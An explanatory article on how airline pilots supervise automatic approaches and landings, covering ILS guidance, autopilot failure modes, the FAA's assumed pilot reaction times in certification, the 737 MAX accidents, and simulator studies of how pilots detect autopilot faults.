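# Pilot supervision of automated flight: guarding the controls, taking over after a malfunction, and experience requirements

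## How two pilots supervise an automatic approach

An instrument approach is the final descent towards a runway that the pilots may not yet be able to see. Radio signals mark the path. A pilot can fly it by hand, but on most airline flights the autopilot flies it while two pilots watch. On some flights the automatic system also lands the aircraft, which is called autoland. Airbus' *Autoland Tests* (2023) describes autoland as intended for landing in visibility too poor for a manual landing, though crews also use it in good weather, for practice or when they are tired.

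Autoland seldom fails. *Automatic Landings in Daily Operation*, a 2011 article by Norden in Airbus's safety magazine, reports that one European airline recorded 725 automatic landings over three years and counted five as unsuccessful, none with significant consequences. The pilots must catch the rare approach that goes wrong, after many that needed no intervention, and be flying the aircraft by hand a few seconds later.

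### The automatic flight system

Three devices control the aircraft or guide the pilot. The autopilot moves the control surfaces through motors. The autothrottle, or autothrust, sets engine power. The flight director only draws bars on the pilot's attitude display, which show how much to pitch and bank so that a pilot flying by hand can follow the same guidance an autopilot would. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats all three as parts of one flight guidance system in *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016).

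On the descent to the runway, the autopilot holds the path with the elevators (the hinged tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down), and the autothrottle holds the airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 1.2 — Automation* (2000), in other phases the autothrottle holds a thrust setting and the autopilot controls airspeed by pitching the nose. So a pilot needs to know which device is controlling the speed at any moment.

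Pilots can see what the automation is doing on the mode display (formally the flight mode annunciator). A mode is the rule the system is following, such as holding a heading or tracking a landing beam. An armed mode takes over once its conditions are met, without further action from the pilot. The display shows both active and armed modes as abbreviations on each pilot's instruments. Under US rules, the position of a selector switch does not count as an indication of the mode, because it shows only what somebody selected. Airlines train pilots in routines for reading the display. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO (2022), recommends two routines, including one in which both pilots verbalize, verify and monitor.

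The path comes from the instrument landing system, or ILS, a pair of transmitters at the runway. The localizer, whose antenna stands beyond the far end, gives left-right guidance. It transmits two tones, one stronger to the left of the centreline and one stronger to the right, and a receiver in the aircraft compares them. The aircraft is lined up when the tones are equally strong. The glideslope transmitter, about 1,000 feet past the start of the runway, gives vertical guidance, usually along a three-degree descent, which is roughly 300 feet of height for every nautical mile still to fly.

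In the cockpit, each signal moves a pointer along a scale marked with dots. The aircraft is "one dot" off when the pointer has moved from the centre to the first mark. A dot measures an angle, so the same reading means a smaller error in distance as the runway gets closer. On the usual glideslope scale, one dot is about a third of a degree, which is just over 100 feet of height at three nautical miles from the transmitter and about 35 feet at one. Boeing's *737-300/400/500 Flight Crew Training Manual* (2002) sets one dot as the outer limit for an ordinary ILS approach and requires an immediate go-around (breaking off the approach and climbing away) if a pointer is at full deflection in cloud.

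### From the landing beam to the runway

The pilot flying controls the flight path. The pilot monitoring checks it, and usually works the radio and moves levers on request. Switching on the autopilot does not change these roles. The FAA holds in *Flightpath Management* (2022) that the pilot flying is always controlling the airplane, whether automation is on or off, and that the pilot monitoring should always be ready and able to intervene.

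Boeing's 2002 manual describes the approach sequence for an older 737, which is much the same on newer airliners. Before the approach, the pilot flying briefs the other pilot on the route, the minimum heights and the plan for a go-around. The pilots tune the ILS and check its identifying signal. Air traffic control then typically gives them a heading that crosses the localizer beam.

The pilot flying selects approach mode only when the crew have tuned and identified the ILS, the aircraft is on a heading to intercept the localizer beam, both pointers are in the proper position on the display, and the controller has cleared the approach. Both pilots then check the mode display to see that the localizer and glideslope modes are armed. For an automatic landing, the crew also engage a second autopilot. As the aircraft reaches the beam, the autopilot turns to follow it, banking by as much as 30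 degrees, and the localizer mode changes from armed to active. The crew call out the change.

When the glideslope pointer starts to move, the pilot flying calls for the landing gear and more flap, and the pilot monitoring moves the levers. Once the autopilot has captured the glideslope, they set landing flap and the final speed, run the landing checklist and dial in the altitude for a possible go-around.

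The pilots also need to check that the glideslope signal is genuine. Boeing reports incidents in which aircraft followed a false signal, with the pointer centred throughout, because someone had left the ground transmitter in test mode. Airbus' *Let's Use xLS* describes another hazard, the secondary glideslopes that ILS antennas produce above the true one. The pointer alone may not reveal either error, so the crew compare height with distance. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft should be about 1,500 feet above it.

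Below 1,500 feet the system arms the flare, the nose-up manoeuvre that softens the touchdown. Both pilots must see the word FLARE on the mode display, because it confirms that the second autopilot is fully engaged. By 1,000 feet in cloud, or 500 feet in clear conditions, the approach must be stable, meaning the aircraft is on the correct path, in the landing configuration, with suitable power, descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute, and flying between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it. The pilot monitoring calls out any significant deviation. If the approach becomes unstable below those heights, the crew go around.

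At 140 knots on a three-degree slope, an aircraft descends about 12 feet a second, so the pilots have about 40 seconds left before reaching the ground at 500 feet and about 16 seconds at 200 feet.

Near the decision height, the pilot monitoring begins looking outside as well as at the instruments. At that height, the crew must see enough of the runway or its lights to continue; otherwise they go around. If only one autopilot is engaged, the pilot flying disconnects it at or above a set minimum height and lands by hand. If two are engaged, the system flares the aircraft, reduces thrust and touches down. On this 737, the pilot flying then immediately disconnects the autopilots and uses the rudder pedals to keep the aircraft straight. Some other types steer themselves along the runway.

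### Landing categories and faults

Landing minimums determine how far a crew may descend without seeing the runway. They are the lowest decision height and visibility at which the crew may continue. Visibility is given as runway visual range, which instruments at the runway measure. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018) has three categories, not counting special authorizations.

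| Category | Decision height above the touchdown zone | Runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or more | 1,800 feet or more |
| II | Below 200 feet, but at least 100 | 1,000 feet or more |
| III | Below 100 feet, or none | Below 1,000 feet; 300 feet is the lowest for US operators |

The aircraft, the crew and the runway installation each have to qualify, and whichever has the highest limit sets the minimums for the approach.

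For Category III approaches, the FAA also considers what happens if part of the system fails. A fail-passive system causes no significant change in the aircraft's path or attitude when it fails, but it may stop flying the approach. The 737 MAX has two autopilots that can work this way. According to Boeing's *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, the controls respond to whichever autopilot commands the smaller movement. If one autopilot develops a fault, the other counteracts it. Both then disengage with little disturbance, and a light and a sound warn the pilots. A pilot must then take over because neither autopilot is flying the aircraft.

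A fail-operational system can lose any single component and still complete the landing. One way to build it is with three autopilots, so that if one fails, the other two can still be compared with each other. Such a system generally has an alert height, at or below 200 feet, instead of a decision height. If a redundant part fails above the alert height, the crew go around. Below it, the aircraft can land using the remaining parts, and the crew do not need to see the runway first.

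Fail-passive systems typically have a decision height of at least 50 feet, about four seconds before touchdown at the descent rate above. Below that height the pilot is the backup, whereas in a fail-operational system another part of the machine is the backup for a single fault. Boeing's instructions for the older 737 reflect the fail-passive case. If the autopilots disengage below 800 feet, a red light flashes and a wailer sounds. The pilot may then land by hand or go around on a Category II approach, but must go around by hand at once on a Category III approach.

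The FAA wants callouts to cover failures and mode changes as well as heights. It also warns against crew callouts below 100 feet that would demand too much concentration from the pilot monitoring, and recommends automatic height callouts.

### Guarding the controls

Boeing instructs 737 crews to "guard the flight controls" during any automatic approach or landing where the ILS signal may be unreliable, and repeats the advice for Category III. It lists these controls as the wheel, the pedals and the thrust levers. Crews guard them by keeping their hands and feet on or beside them while the autopilot flies, ready to override or disconnect it at once.

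The first instruction matters mostly in good weather. Vehicles and other aircraft near the ILS antennas can bend the beams, and an autopilot following a bent beam may move the controls suddenly at very low height. Controllers keep the areas near the antennas clear in poor weather, but in the United States they do not have to when the cloud base is above 800 feet and visibility is better than two miles.

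The cockpit is laid out so that a pilot whose hands are already on the controls can disconnect the automation quickly. US rules require a quick-disconnect button for the autopilot on each control wheel (or equivalent) and one for the autothrottle on the thrust levers. The FAA adds that pilots should be able to reach the autopilot button without shifting their grip. Disconnecting is normally the right response when something goes wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation advises against overpowering an engaged autopilot except where the aircraft's manuals allow it. Norden draws the same lesson from an Airbus landing at New York's Kennedy airport in a strong crosswind with a disturbed localizer signal, in which the aircraft veered left and hit two runway edge lights. In Norden's view, a crew should disconnect at the first sign of trouble and fly by hand, rather than add rudder inputs of their own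 while the autopilot is still engaged.

Boeing does not specify how close the hands must be to the controls, and pilots disagree. In a 2004 thread on the forum PPRuNe, *"Guarding" the controls while on autopilot*, a pilot writing as Centaurus asked whether guarding meant grasping the wheel and thrust levers or resting relaxed hands on the knees. A 767 pilot replied that crews at their airline held the controls lightly, as if flying. At another airline, the pilot not flying guarded the controls, with one hand behind the thrust levers and the other palm-up on a knee. One sceptic estimated that keeping hands on the controls saved about half a second and mocked colleagues who thought it mattered. Another pilot answered that a 747-400 pilot could have to take over 20 feet above the ground with nothing visible outside.

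Half a second is about six feet of descent before the flare, so the sceptic's objection is reasonable at 1,000 feet but much weaker at 20. These anonymous posts show that practice varies, but not which practice is most common. One contributor gave a different reason for holding the controls. In aircraft with back-driven controls, which move when the autopilot moves the control surfaces, the pilot can feel how hard the autopilot is working. Simulator experiments have tested whether this feedback helps people notice a failure. Regulators also assume a pilot reaction time when they approve an autopilot.

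### When an automated approach becomes unsafe

An automated approach is unsafe once the aircraft's path, speed or configuration, or the guidance signal, no longer allows a safe landing, even if no warning has sounded.

The signal that the autopilot follows may be wrong. Norden describes an Airbus that was landing automatically at Singapore when the localizer signal became unreliable for about ten seconds, starting at 300 feet. A red warning came on near 200 feet, and the crew, who could see the runway, disconnected the autopilot and landed by hand.

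The autopilot can be in the wrong mode even when every signal is correct. If it is still following a programmed route when it captures the glideslope, the aircraft can start down without having captured the localizer. Boeing therefore cautions crews to check the localizer pointer. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that poor interaction with automatic systems was a causal factor in 20 percent of 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997. *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck*, from Singapore's aviation authority (CAAS), describes 50 cases of automation trouble, and the pilots did not regain the intended path in good time in any of them.

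If thrust is too low, an autopilot holds the glideslope by raising the nose, so the aircraft slows while the ILS deviation pointers stay centred. *Autoland*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, lists an Airbus A320 that continued an ILS approach to Muscat in 2019 with insufficient thrust.

A failed sensor can cause the same loss of airspeed. The radio altimeter measures height above the ground, and the automatic system uses this height to time the flare and close the throttles. If the altimeter reads zero too early, the autothrottle may cut the power well short of the runway, as happened to a Turkish Airlines 737 near Amsterdam in 2009.

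Regulators limit which qualified pilots may fly the hardest approaches, partly through experience gating, which allows an operation only to people who have reached a set amount of relevant experience. For example, a US airline captain with under 100 hours in command on an aircraft type must use higher landing minimums.

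## The pilot reaction times assumed in autopilot certification

US regulators can approve an airliner's autopilot even if some of its faults would be dangerous without a pilot to correct them. Rule 25.1329 covers the whole flight guidance system. Paragraph (g), in *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, forbids hazardous loads on the aircraft and hazardous deviations from its path, including after a malfunction, on the assumption that the pilot starts to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time". The manufacturer's argument that the design is safe enough to approve, called the safety case, therefore depends partly on the pilot.

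Other paragraphs limit what the manufacturer may expect of that pilot. When the autopilot disconnects, each pilot must get a warning they can see and hear. Pushing against an engaged autopilot must not create a hazard. If the autopilot disconnects in abnormal conditions, the crew must be able to recover without exceptional skill, strength or alertness.

The rule does not specify reaction times in seconds, but the FAA does in advisory circular AC 25.1329-1C, which describes one acceptable way to comply with the rule.

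### From fault to recovery

To test an autopilot, a crew introduces a fault in flight or in a simulator and records how far the aircraft strays before the pilot recovers it. The FAA divides the test into four steps: the fault, the pilot's recognition of it, the pilot's reaction and the recovery.

The crew introduce the fault at the most harmful combination of weight, balance, flap setting, height, speed and thrust. The fault may be a hardover, which drives a control quickly. The FAA regards hardovers as easy to detect because the aircraft moves sharply. A slowover drives the control slowly and may be too gentle to feel until the aircraft is well off its path. In a passive failure, the autopilot stops correcting and the aircraft may drift, but there may be no obvious effect at first.

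Recognition is the point at which a pilot who cannot see outside should realise they need to act. After a hardover, the cue may be a lurch, a steep bank or an alert. The FAA normally expects recognition to take at least one second, and a manufacturer that wants to assume a shorter time has to justify it.

For a slowover on an ILS approach, the threshold is measured in dots of deviation on the glideslope scale. The FAA considers one dot reasonable when the wind changes markedly with height. In smooth air, when the pointer normally stays within a fraction of its own width, even less than half a dot may be suitable. One dot is also Boeing's outer limit for an ordinary ILS approach, so the safety case can allow for a pilot who doesn't notice the slowover until the aircraft reaches that limit.

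Movement of the control column or wheel does not count as recognition on its own. A pilot guarding a back-driven wheel might feel it turn before the aircraft banks, but the manufacturer gets no credit for that. The FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1968), an earlier version of the circular, was less strict and lists abnormal control movement among the first signs of a malfunction. The stricter rule is safer because practice varies, and a pilot whose hands are resting on their knees can't feel the controls move.

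Reaction time is the time between the pilot recognising a malfunction and first acting to correct it. The FAA allows three seconds in climb, cruise, descent and holding, and one second in manoeuvring flight such as turns. It also allows one second on approach, where it assumes the pilot is monitoring carefully and will respond rapidly. In the last part of the landing, for example below 80 feet, it allows no delay after recognition.

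The test pilot recognises the fault, waits for the prescribed delay and then acts. The test therefore shows what the aircraft does in that time, but not whether an airline pilot would need longer to react.

In the recovery, the pilot must be able to return the aircraft to a normal attitude by hand without dangerous manoeuvres or excessive force. The pilot may disconnect the autopilot or overpower it. When the test measures lost height, the pull-up should add no more than about 0.5 g, or half the acceleration due to gravity, because a harder pull would make the fault look less serious than it is.

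The delays of three seconds and one second go back at least to the 1968 circular. Earlier test programmes had accepted three seconds between the aircraft's response and the pilot's correction, and used an accelerometer or similar instrument to detect the response. The FAA pointed out that pilots have no such instrument in normal operations, so it started the delay when the pilot recognised the malfunction. It called the delays reasonable because operating procedures already required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and autopilot at all times. The circular contains no measurements of how long pilots take to react. According to the FAA, it stayed in force until July 2006. The same delays appear in the 2014 circular.

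Later revisions do not appear to have changed these reaction times. Change 1, which the FAA issued in May 2016, removed references to a disused landing system and replaced the term "pilot-not-flying" with "pilot monitoring". It did not change the pages on recognition and reaction. The FAA now lists the document as active under the title *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014). The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, a trade body, still described the same figures as current guidance in its *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023).

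### How delay turns into lost height

A simplified model shows why reaction time matters. Suppose an aircraft is exactly on its approach path when a fault adds a steady downward acceleration, *a*. The pilot starts the recovery *T* seconds later. By then the aircraft is ½*aT*² below the path and moving away from it at a speed of *aT*.

The pilot now pulls up at 0.5 g. It takes *aT*/(0.5*g*) seconds to stop the aircraft moving further below the path, and it loses more height in that time. The total is:

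Height lost = ½*aT*² × (1 + *a*/(0.5*g*))

For a fault of 0.1 g, the results are as follows.

| Time from fault to start of recovery | One way to reach that time | Height lost below the path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1 second to recognise, 1 to react | 8 feet |
| 4 seconds | 3 seconds to recognise, 1 to react | 31 feet |
| 8 seconds | 7 seconds to recognise, 1 to react | 124 feet |

Doubling the time before the pilot responds quadruples the height lost. The two-second row adds the shortest recognition time the FAA normally accepts for a hardover to its reaction time for an approach. A pilot who took six seconds longer to notice the fault would lose about 16 times as much height.

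In a real fault, the aircraft's speed changes, many autopilots can move the controls only a limited distance, and the acceleration would probably not stay constant for eight seconds. By then, the aircraft in the model is descending about three times as fast as normal, which an attentive pilot would probably have seen on the instruments.

In a slower fault, or slowover, the height lost depends much more on how small a deviation the pilot notices than on how quickly the pilot reacts. If the fault adds only 0.01 g, the aircraft takes about 15 seconds to sink 35 feet below the path, which is one dot at one nautical mile from the transmitter. If the pilot notices then and takes one second to react, the total loss is about 41 feet. Another second of delay would add only 5 feet, but noticing the fault at half a dot would reduce the loss to about 21 feet.

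### The lowest height for using the autopilot

The height loss from the tests helps to determine how close to the ground a crew may leave the autopilot on.

On an approach with vertical guidance, such as an ILS approach, the FAA compares the aircraft's worst dip after a fault with a line beneath the normal path. The line rises one foot for every 29 feet from the runway, an angle of about two degrees, while the normal path rises at three degrees. In the 1968 version, the line starts 15 feet above the runway threshold. The lowest permitted height is the one at which a fault would make the aircraft's path just touch the line.

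If the normal path crosses the threshold at 50 feet, it is about 52 feet above the line at a height of 100 feet, and about 86 feet above it at 200 feet. In the simplified model, the 31-foot dip stays above the line all the way to the runway. At 140 knots, the 124-foot dip stays above it only if the fault occurs above about 430 feet. A slower pilot reaction could therefore mean that the crew must disconnect the autopilot several hundred feet up instead of using it almost to the runway.

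The calculation is simpler for an approach without vertical guidance. If the autopilot is not fail-passive, the minimum is typically the greater of 50 feet above the runway and twice the height loss. The three delays in the table would give minimums of 50 feet, 62 feet and nearly 250 feet. A fail-passive autopilot can typically stay engaged down to 50 feet, although the FAA wants manufacturers to consider how hard it would be for the pilot to take over in a strong crosswind.

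Under an old US rule, described in the FAA's *Revision to Minimum Altitudes for the Use of an Autopilot* (1997), airlines could not use an autopilot en route below 500 feet above the terrain, or below twice the maximum altitude loss given in the flight manual for a malfunction in cruise, whichever was higher. Doubling the loss leaves room for a pilot who is somewhat slower than the test pilot. In the model, though, the loss grows with the square of the time, so a pilot who takes only about 40 percent longer uses up all of that room.

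The FAA was stricter about automatic landings. Its 1965 amendment, *Minimum Altitudes for Use of Automatic Pilot*, allowed airlines to use an autopilot down to touchdown only if the flight manual listed no altitude loss for a malfunction. This left no allowance for a pilot's reaction time close to touchdown, where the aircraft has no height to lose. Two industry associations objected that the rule would exclude systems whose small deviations were easy to control. The agency replied that it did not count small changes during a normal handover to the pilot, but it refused to approve any system that could introduce an unintended response of its own, "however small".

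The 1997 revision let airlines seek approval to engage the autopilot below 500 feet after takeoff. The FAA expected this to improve safety because pilots who were not busy flying by hand could pay more attention to other traffic and spot deviations more easily. The agency supported this claim about human monitoring with comments from industry and pilots' groups rather than measurements.

The FAA's *Minimum Altitudes for Use of Autopilots* (2014) rewrote the operating rules by phase of flight. It kept the old heights as defaults so that airlines with older autopilots could continue operating as before. The en route minimum did not change, but for takeoff and approach, an airline can now get approval for lower heights if the aircraft's flight manual supports them. The FAA can still require a higher minimum than the manual's.

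On approach, the default minimum height for using the autopilot is 50 feet below the minimum height for the procedure or twice the altitude loss, whichever is higher. The limits are lower for an approved autopilot that is following a guidance signal. In poor weather, it may stay on down to 50 feet plus the altitude loss once the pilot can see the runway environment. In good visual conditions, the limit is the altitude loss or 50 feet, whichever is higher. For the 31-foot loss in the model, these two limits are 81 feet and 50 feet.

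The FAA justified the lower limits partly on the grounds that a pilot looking outside can recognise a deviation immediately. These limits depend more heavily on that assumption because they include the altitude loss once instead of twice. None of the minimums applies when the aircraft is using an approved automatic landing mode.

### Failures too gentle to notice

An upset that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began investigating in 1991 shows how long a crew can take to recognize a fault. According to the FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, an airliner was cruising at about 31,000 feet when its crew saw failure lights for the inertial navigation system. They checked their instruments and found the aircraft in a steep right bank. It lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached supersonic speed before they regained control. Nobody was hurt.

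Investigators found that an autopilot failure could roll the aircraft so slowly that the crew might barely perceive it. A three-second reaction allowance in cruise is little help then, because it begins only when the pilot has recognised the problem.

The incident contributed to a change in FAA policy. The agency had traditionally treated autopilots as conveniences that did not relieve the crew of responsibility for the flight path. It had accepted that pilots would notice a problem through training and procedures, a dedicated alert, or natural cues such as a change in attitude or engine noise. After reviewing accidents and incidents, it concluded that natural cues alone were not reliable enough.

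One reason was slow failures, and the other was that an autopilot can hide changes a pilot flying by hand would feel. As ice builds up on the aircraft, for example, the autopilot keeps compensating until it reaches the limit of its control and disconnects. The pilot then suddenly has to fly an aircraft that is out of trim, close to a stall and handling badly.

In a draft of the policy, published in September 1999, the FAA proposed an alert that would come before the autopilot disconnected or the aircraft reached an unsafe attitude. Possible triggers included an autopilot near the limit of its control, an out-of-trim aircraft, low speed, and unusual bank or pitch. Where possible, the alert was to give the pilots enough time to get their hands on the controls and correct the problem.

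One commenter objected that existing autopilots were safe and that the alerts could make crews more dependent on automation and less likely to monitor it. Others warned of frequent false alarms and pointed out that an autopilot that stayed engaged to give advance warning would prolong the effects of the fault.

The FAA agreed that designers had to avoid nuisance alerts, and it clarified that a fault requiring immediate disconnection should still disconnect the autopilot without warning. But it rejected the argument about dependence, replying that pilots sometimes miss even obvious cues and that the alert was an extra safeguard for a crew that was still supposed to be vigilant. The agency cited serious incidents and accidents to show why the alerts were needed, but neither side in this exchange presented a test of whether such alerts change how closely pilots monitor.

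In 2006 new standards followed, which the Department of Transportation said were needed to address vulnerabilities in flight guidance systems. The present circular includes guidance, headed "bark before bite", on alerts before a significant disturbance. In it the FAA also acknowledges that in cruise, pilots may not notice a slow sideways deviation for a significant period unless the aircraft has a bank-angle alert. The FAA thus changed its assumptions about what pilots notice unaided but kept the 1968 figures for how fast they act once they notice.

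### The responses assumed for the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX accidents tested a different assumption, that a pilot who notices a problem will respond to it correctly. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, in March 2019. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died.

The system involved was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), not the autopilot. MCAS acted only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. It moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights, one sensor gave a falsely high reading. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later.

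The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard. Boeing assumed that crews would readily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and could counter it by pulling on the control column. They would then immediately trim away the extra force on the column and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. On that basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

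Boeing had pilots try out the failure in a simulator, where the stabilizer moved, the column grew heavier and the nose dropped. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause these effects, so the pilots did not also get the shaking control column that warns of a stall, or the alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, both of which the same fault would produce. The FAA's autopilot circular, by contrast, calls for a simulated autopilot fault to affect the aircraft and its systems as the real one would.

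Crews on three actual flights faced the combination. On the Lion Air flight before the accident, a different crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the electric trim. The problem returned when the captain switched it back on, so the captain switched it off again and the crew completed the flight using manual trim.

The crew of flight 610 countered more than 20 movements over about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain first used the trim switches about 12 seconds after the first movement began, and only partly reversed it. The crew later switched off the electric trim while the aircraft was still out of trim. The flight data suggest they switched it back on shortly before the final nose-down movement.

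The crews acted, sometimes within seconds, but they did not immediately start the runaway-stabilizer procedure, as Boeing had assumed they would. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. In an NTSB announcement, chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the assumptions used to approve the aircraft and the crews' real-world experience.

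This evidence shows that an assumed reaction time is a poor safeguard when the pilot has to work out which of several problems to deal with first. An autopilot hardover is simpler in this respect, because disconnecting is normally the right response whatever the cause. The evidence does not show that the autopilot circular's times are wrong.

A joint review of the MAX by several aviation authorities criticised the reaction times more directly. As GAMA reports, the reviewers found that manufacturers seemed to be treating the FAA's instructions for test pilots as a design assumption that any pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, with one second to recognise the fault and three to react. A test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, whereas an airline pilot on an ordinary flight isn't expecting one and may be startled. The reviewers identified no studies that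 supported the FAA's figures, and cited several in which pilots took much longer.

The 1968 circular partly addressed this problem by allowing the test pilot to know the purpose of the flight but not when the fault would come. Even so, a pilot who is waiting for a fault does not represent well a pilot who has seen hundreds of normal approaches.

### What has changed since the accidents

The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop better ways to check assumptions about pilots. It noted that a 2002 study by the FAA and industry had found no method for estimating the probability of human error in using a particular design.

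Boeing developed new MCAS software with additional layers of protection. In 2020, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Once the FAA has issued certain regulations that the Act calls for, manufacturers of new or amended airliner designs will have to account for realistic pilot response times and support them with test data, analysis or other technical validation. The Act also required the FAA to ensure that manufacturers evaluate new aircraft with airline pilots of varying levels of experience.

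In a presentation on its response to the Act, the FAA (2021) said it was starting to review research on how quickly pilots respond to alerts. Europe's regulator issued guidance in 2022 on human factors in assessing system failures. In 2024, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* standardised the criteria for assessing the safety of aircraft systems, including flight controls.

Manufacturers have proposed keeping standard response times where they are useful, but checking them with representative pilots in realistic conditions, including surprise. In *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), their trade body, GAMA, returned to the question of which pilots should take part.

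The certification rules for new versions of old designs, such as the 737 MAX, are also under review. The FAA set up a committee in 2024 to consider whether these aircraft need new rules, and the committee was still reporting in July 2026, in the FAA's *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026).

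## Simulator experiments on noticing autopilot failures

The FAA's reaction times start when the pilot recognises a fault, so they exclude the time recognition takes. Researchers have measured that time in simulators since the 1960s. They ask a pilot to supervise an autopilot, introduce a fault without warning and record how long the pilot takes to respond.

The experiments had conflicting results on whether pilots notice faults sooner when watching an autopilot or flying by hand. The answer depends largely on which signs of the fault reach the pilot.

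### Faults in which nothing seems to happen

Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues (1968), in *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information*, ran one of the largest of these studies for the FAA. Eighteen pilots, most from airlines, flew 702 approaches in a Boeing 707-720B simulator with frosted windows. The pilots averaged about 16,800 flight hours. Each approach began 12 nautical miles out with the autopilot on, and most faults occurred at a random height between 450 and 100 feet.

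The experimenters mainly used passive failures, in which the autopilot stopped correcting pitch or roll, and slowovers, which changed pitch or roll by about a quarter of a degree per second. The pilot had to say what had failed and disconnect that part of the autopilot. A fault the pilot had not noticed within 30 seconds counted as a miss.

Pilots missed 39 of 216 passive failures but only 5 of 216 slowovers. Those totals combine three levels of warning, with 72 faults of each kind at each level.

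| Warning in the cockpit | Passive failures missed | Mean response | Slowovers missed | Mean response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instrument flags only | 21 of 72 | 15.7 seconds | 2 of 72 | 7.2 seconds |
| Flags and a caution light | 16 of 72 | 14.3 seconds | 2 of 72 | 6.8 seconds |
| Flags, caution light and a panel naming the fault | 2 of 72 | 8.4 seconds | 1 of 72 | 7.2 seconds |

The response times are somewhat longer than pure recognition times, because they include calling out the fault and disconnecting.

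The caution light made little difference, since a pilot who saw it still had to work out what was wrong. The panel, which had a red button for each part of the autopilot, made a large difference because the pilot only had to press the lit button to disconnect the failed part. The simulated monitoring system took five seconds to detect a fault and light the button, and the pilots took only another two or three seconds to respond.

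Every pilot first flew the approaches without extra warnings, so practice may explain part of the improvement over that condition. Practice is unlikely to explain the difference between the caution light and the panel, because the experimenters alternated the order of those two.

Passive failures are hard to notice because a well-trimmed aircraft keeps flying much as before. By the time pilots responded to a passive pitch failure without extra warnings, the nose had moved by only about 0.6 degrees and the rate of descent had changed by about 60 feet per minute, from a normal 640. The pilot has to notice a missing correction, which Vreuls and colleagues considered much harder than noticing a wrong one. Because the aircraft's flight changes so little, the fault also does less harm at first, but the aircraft keeps descending. It came down nearly 150 feet, mostly along its normal path, in the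 15.7 seconds pilots took to respond on average, so a failure at 200 feet could leave the pilot taking over just above the runway.

Another fault the experimenters introduced stopped the flare mode from engaging at 50 feet, and the only warning was an indicator that stayed dark. They judged such mode lights inadequate as warnings below 200 feet. Boeing's check for the word FLARE on the mode display comes much earlier, when the crew still have time to act.

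Each of these pilots flew 39 approaches, nearly all with at least one fault, so they must have realised early on that something would go wrong and were watching for it. An airline pilot on an ordinary flight has no such expectation and would probably miss more faults. But an airline pilot has a colleague also watching, whereas in this simulator the experimenter sat in the first officer's seat.

Gai and Curry's *Failure detection by pilots during automatic landing* (1977) proposed a mathematical model of how a pilot detects a faulty instrument. The model predicts what each instrument should read and compares the prediction with the actual reading. It adds up the discrepancies over time and registers a failure when the total is large enough. A filter lets quick changes through and weakens slow ones, so a gradual drift adds little to the total. Gai and Curry tested the model with two pilots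 on automatic landings. Gawron's review of this research, *Is Something Wrong?* (2019), reports that the pilots detected larger errors sooner than smaller ones, and glideslope errors sooner than airspeed errors.

### Watching the autopilot or flying by hand

One part of the 1968 study suggests that flying by hand more often may not help pilots notice faults. After a pilot had disconnected the faulty part of the autopilot and was flying either pitch or roll by hand, the experimenters made one of the captain's instruments fail. Pilots missed 24 of 216 instrument failures while flying pitch by hand and 34 of 216 while flying roll by hand, compared with 2 of 216 when the autopilot did all the flying.

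The comparison is not quite fair, because only the pilots flying by hand had already had a fault on the approach before the instrument failure, and some of them may still have been thinking about it. In 13 further cases, a pilot had not noticed the autopilot failure when the second fault occurred, and then landed when the experiment's rules called for a go-around.

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, compared the two roles more directly. Fifteen professional pilots made simulated landings with no visibility and varying wind and gusts. The autopilot controlled the plane's vertical and sideways motion, only one of the two, or neither. Pilots noticed a failure significantly faster on an axis the autopilot was flying than on one they were flying themselves, and Gawron reports that they missed failures only on the axes they were flying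 by hand.

Ephrath and Curry separated the effect of workload from the effect of who was flying, and found that who was flying mattered more. Workload was lowest when the pilots only monitored, so having more attention free for checking may be part of the explanation.

Laboratory studies of simpler tasks found the reverse. In an experiment by Laurence Young, people who were watching a system took two to five times as long to notice a change in its behaviour as people who were controlling it. In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, Wickens and Kessel (1977) investigated why Young's results and Ephrath's conflicted.

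The experiments were based on the theory that controlling a system builds a mental model of it. A person who moves a stick and sees the result learns more exactly what each movement should do than someone who only watches. When the system changes, the result no longer matches what the person expects. The person in control also feels their own hand working differently, a second source of information that a watcher lacks.

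Wickens and Kessel themselves pointed out a weakness in the theory. Someone who adapts well to a change may correct for it without realising. The error on the display then disappears, and the only remaining evidence is what they feel in their hand, which people tend to notice less than what they see.

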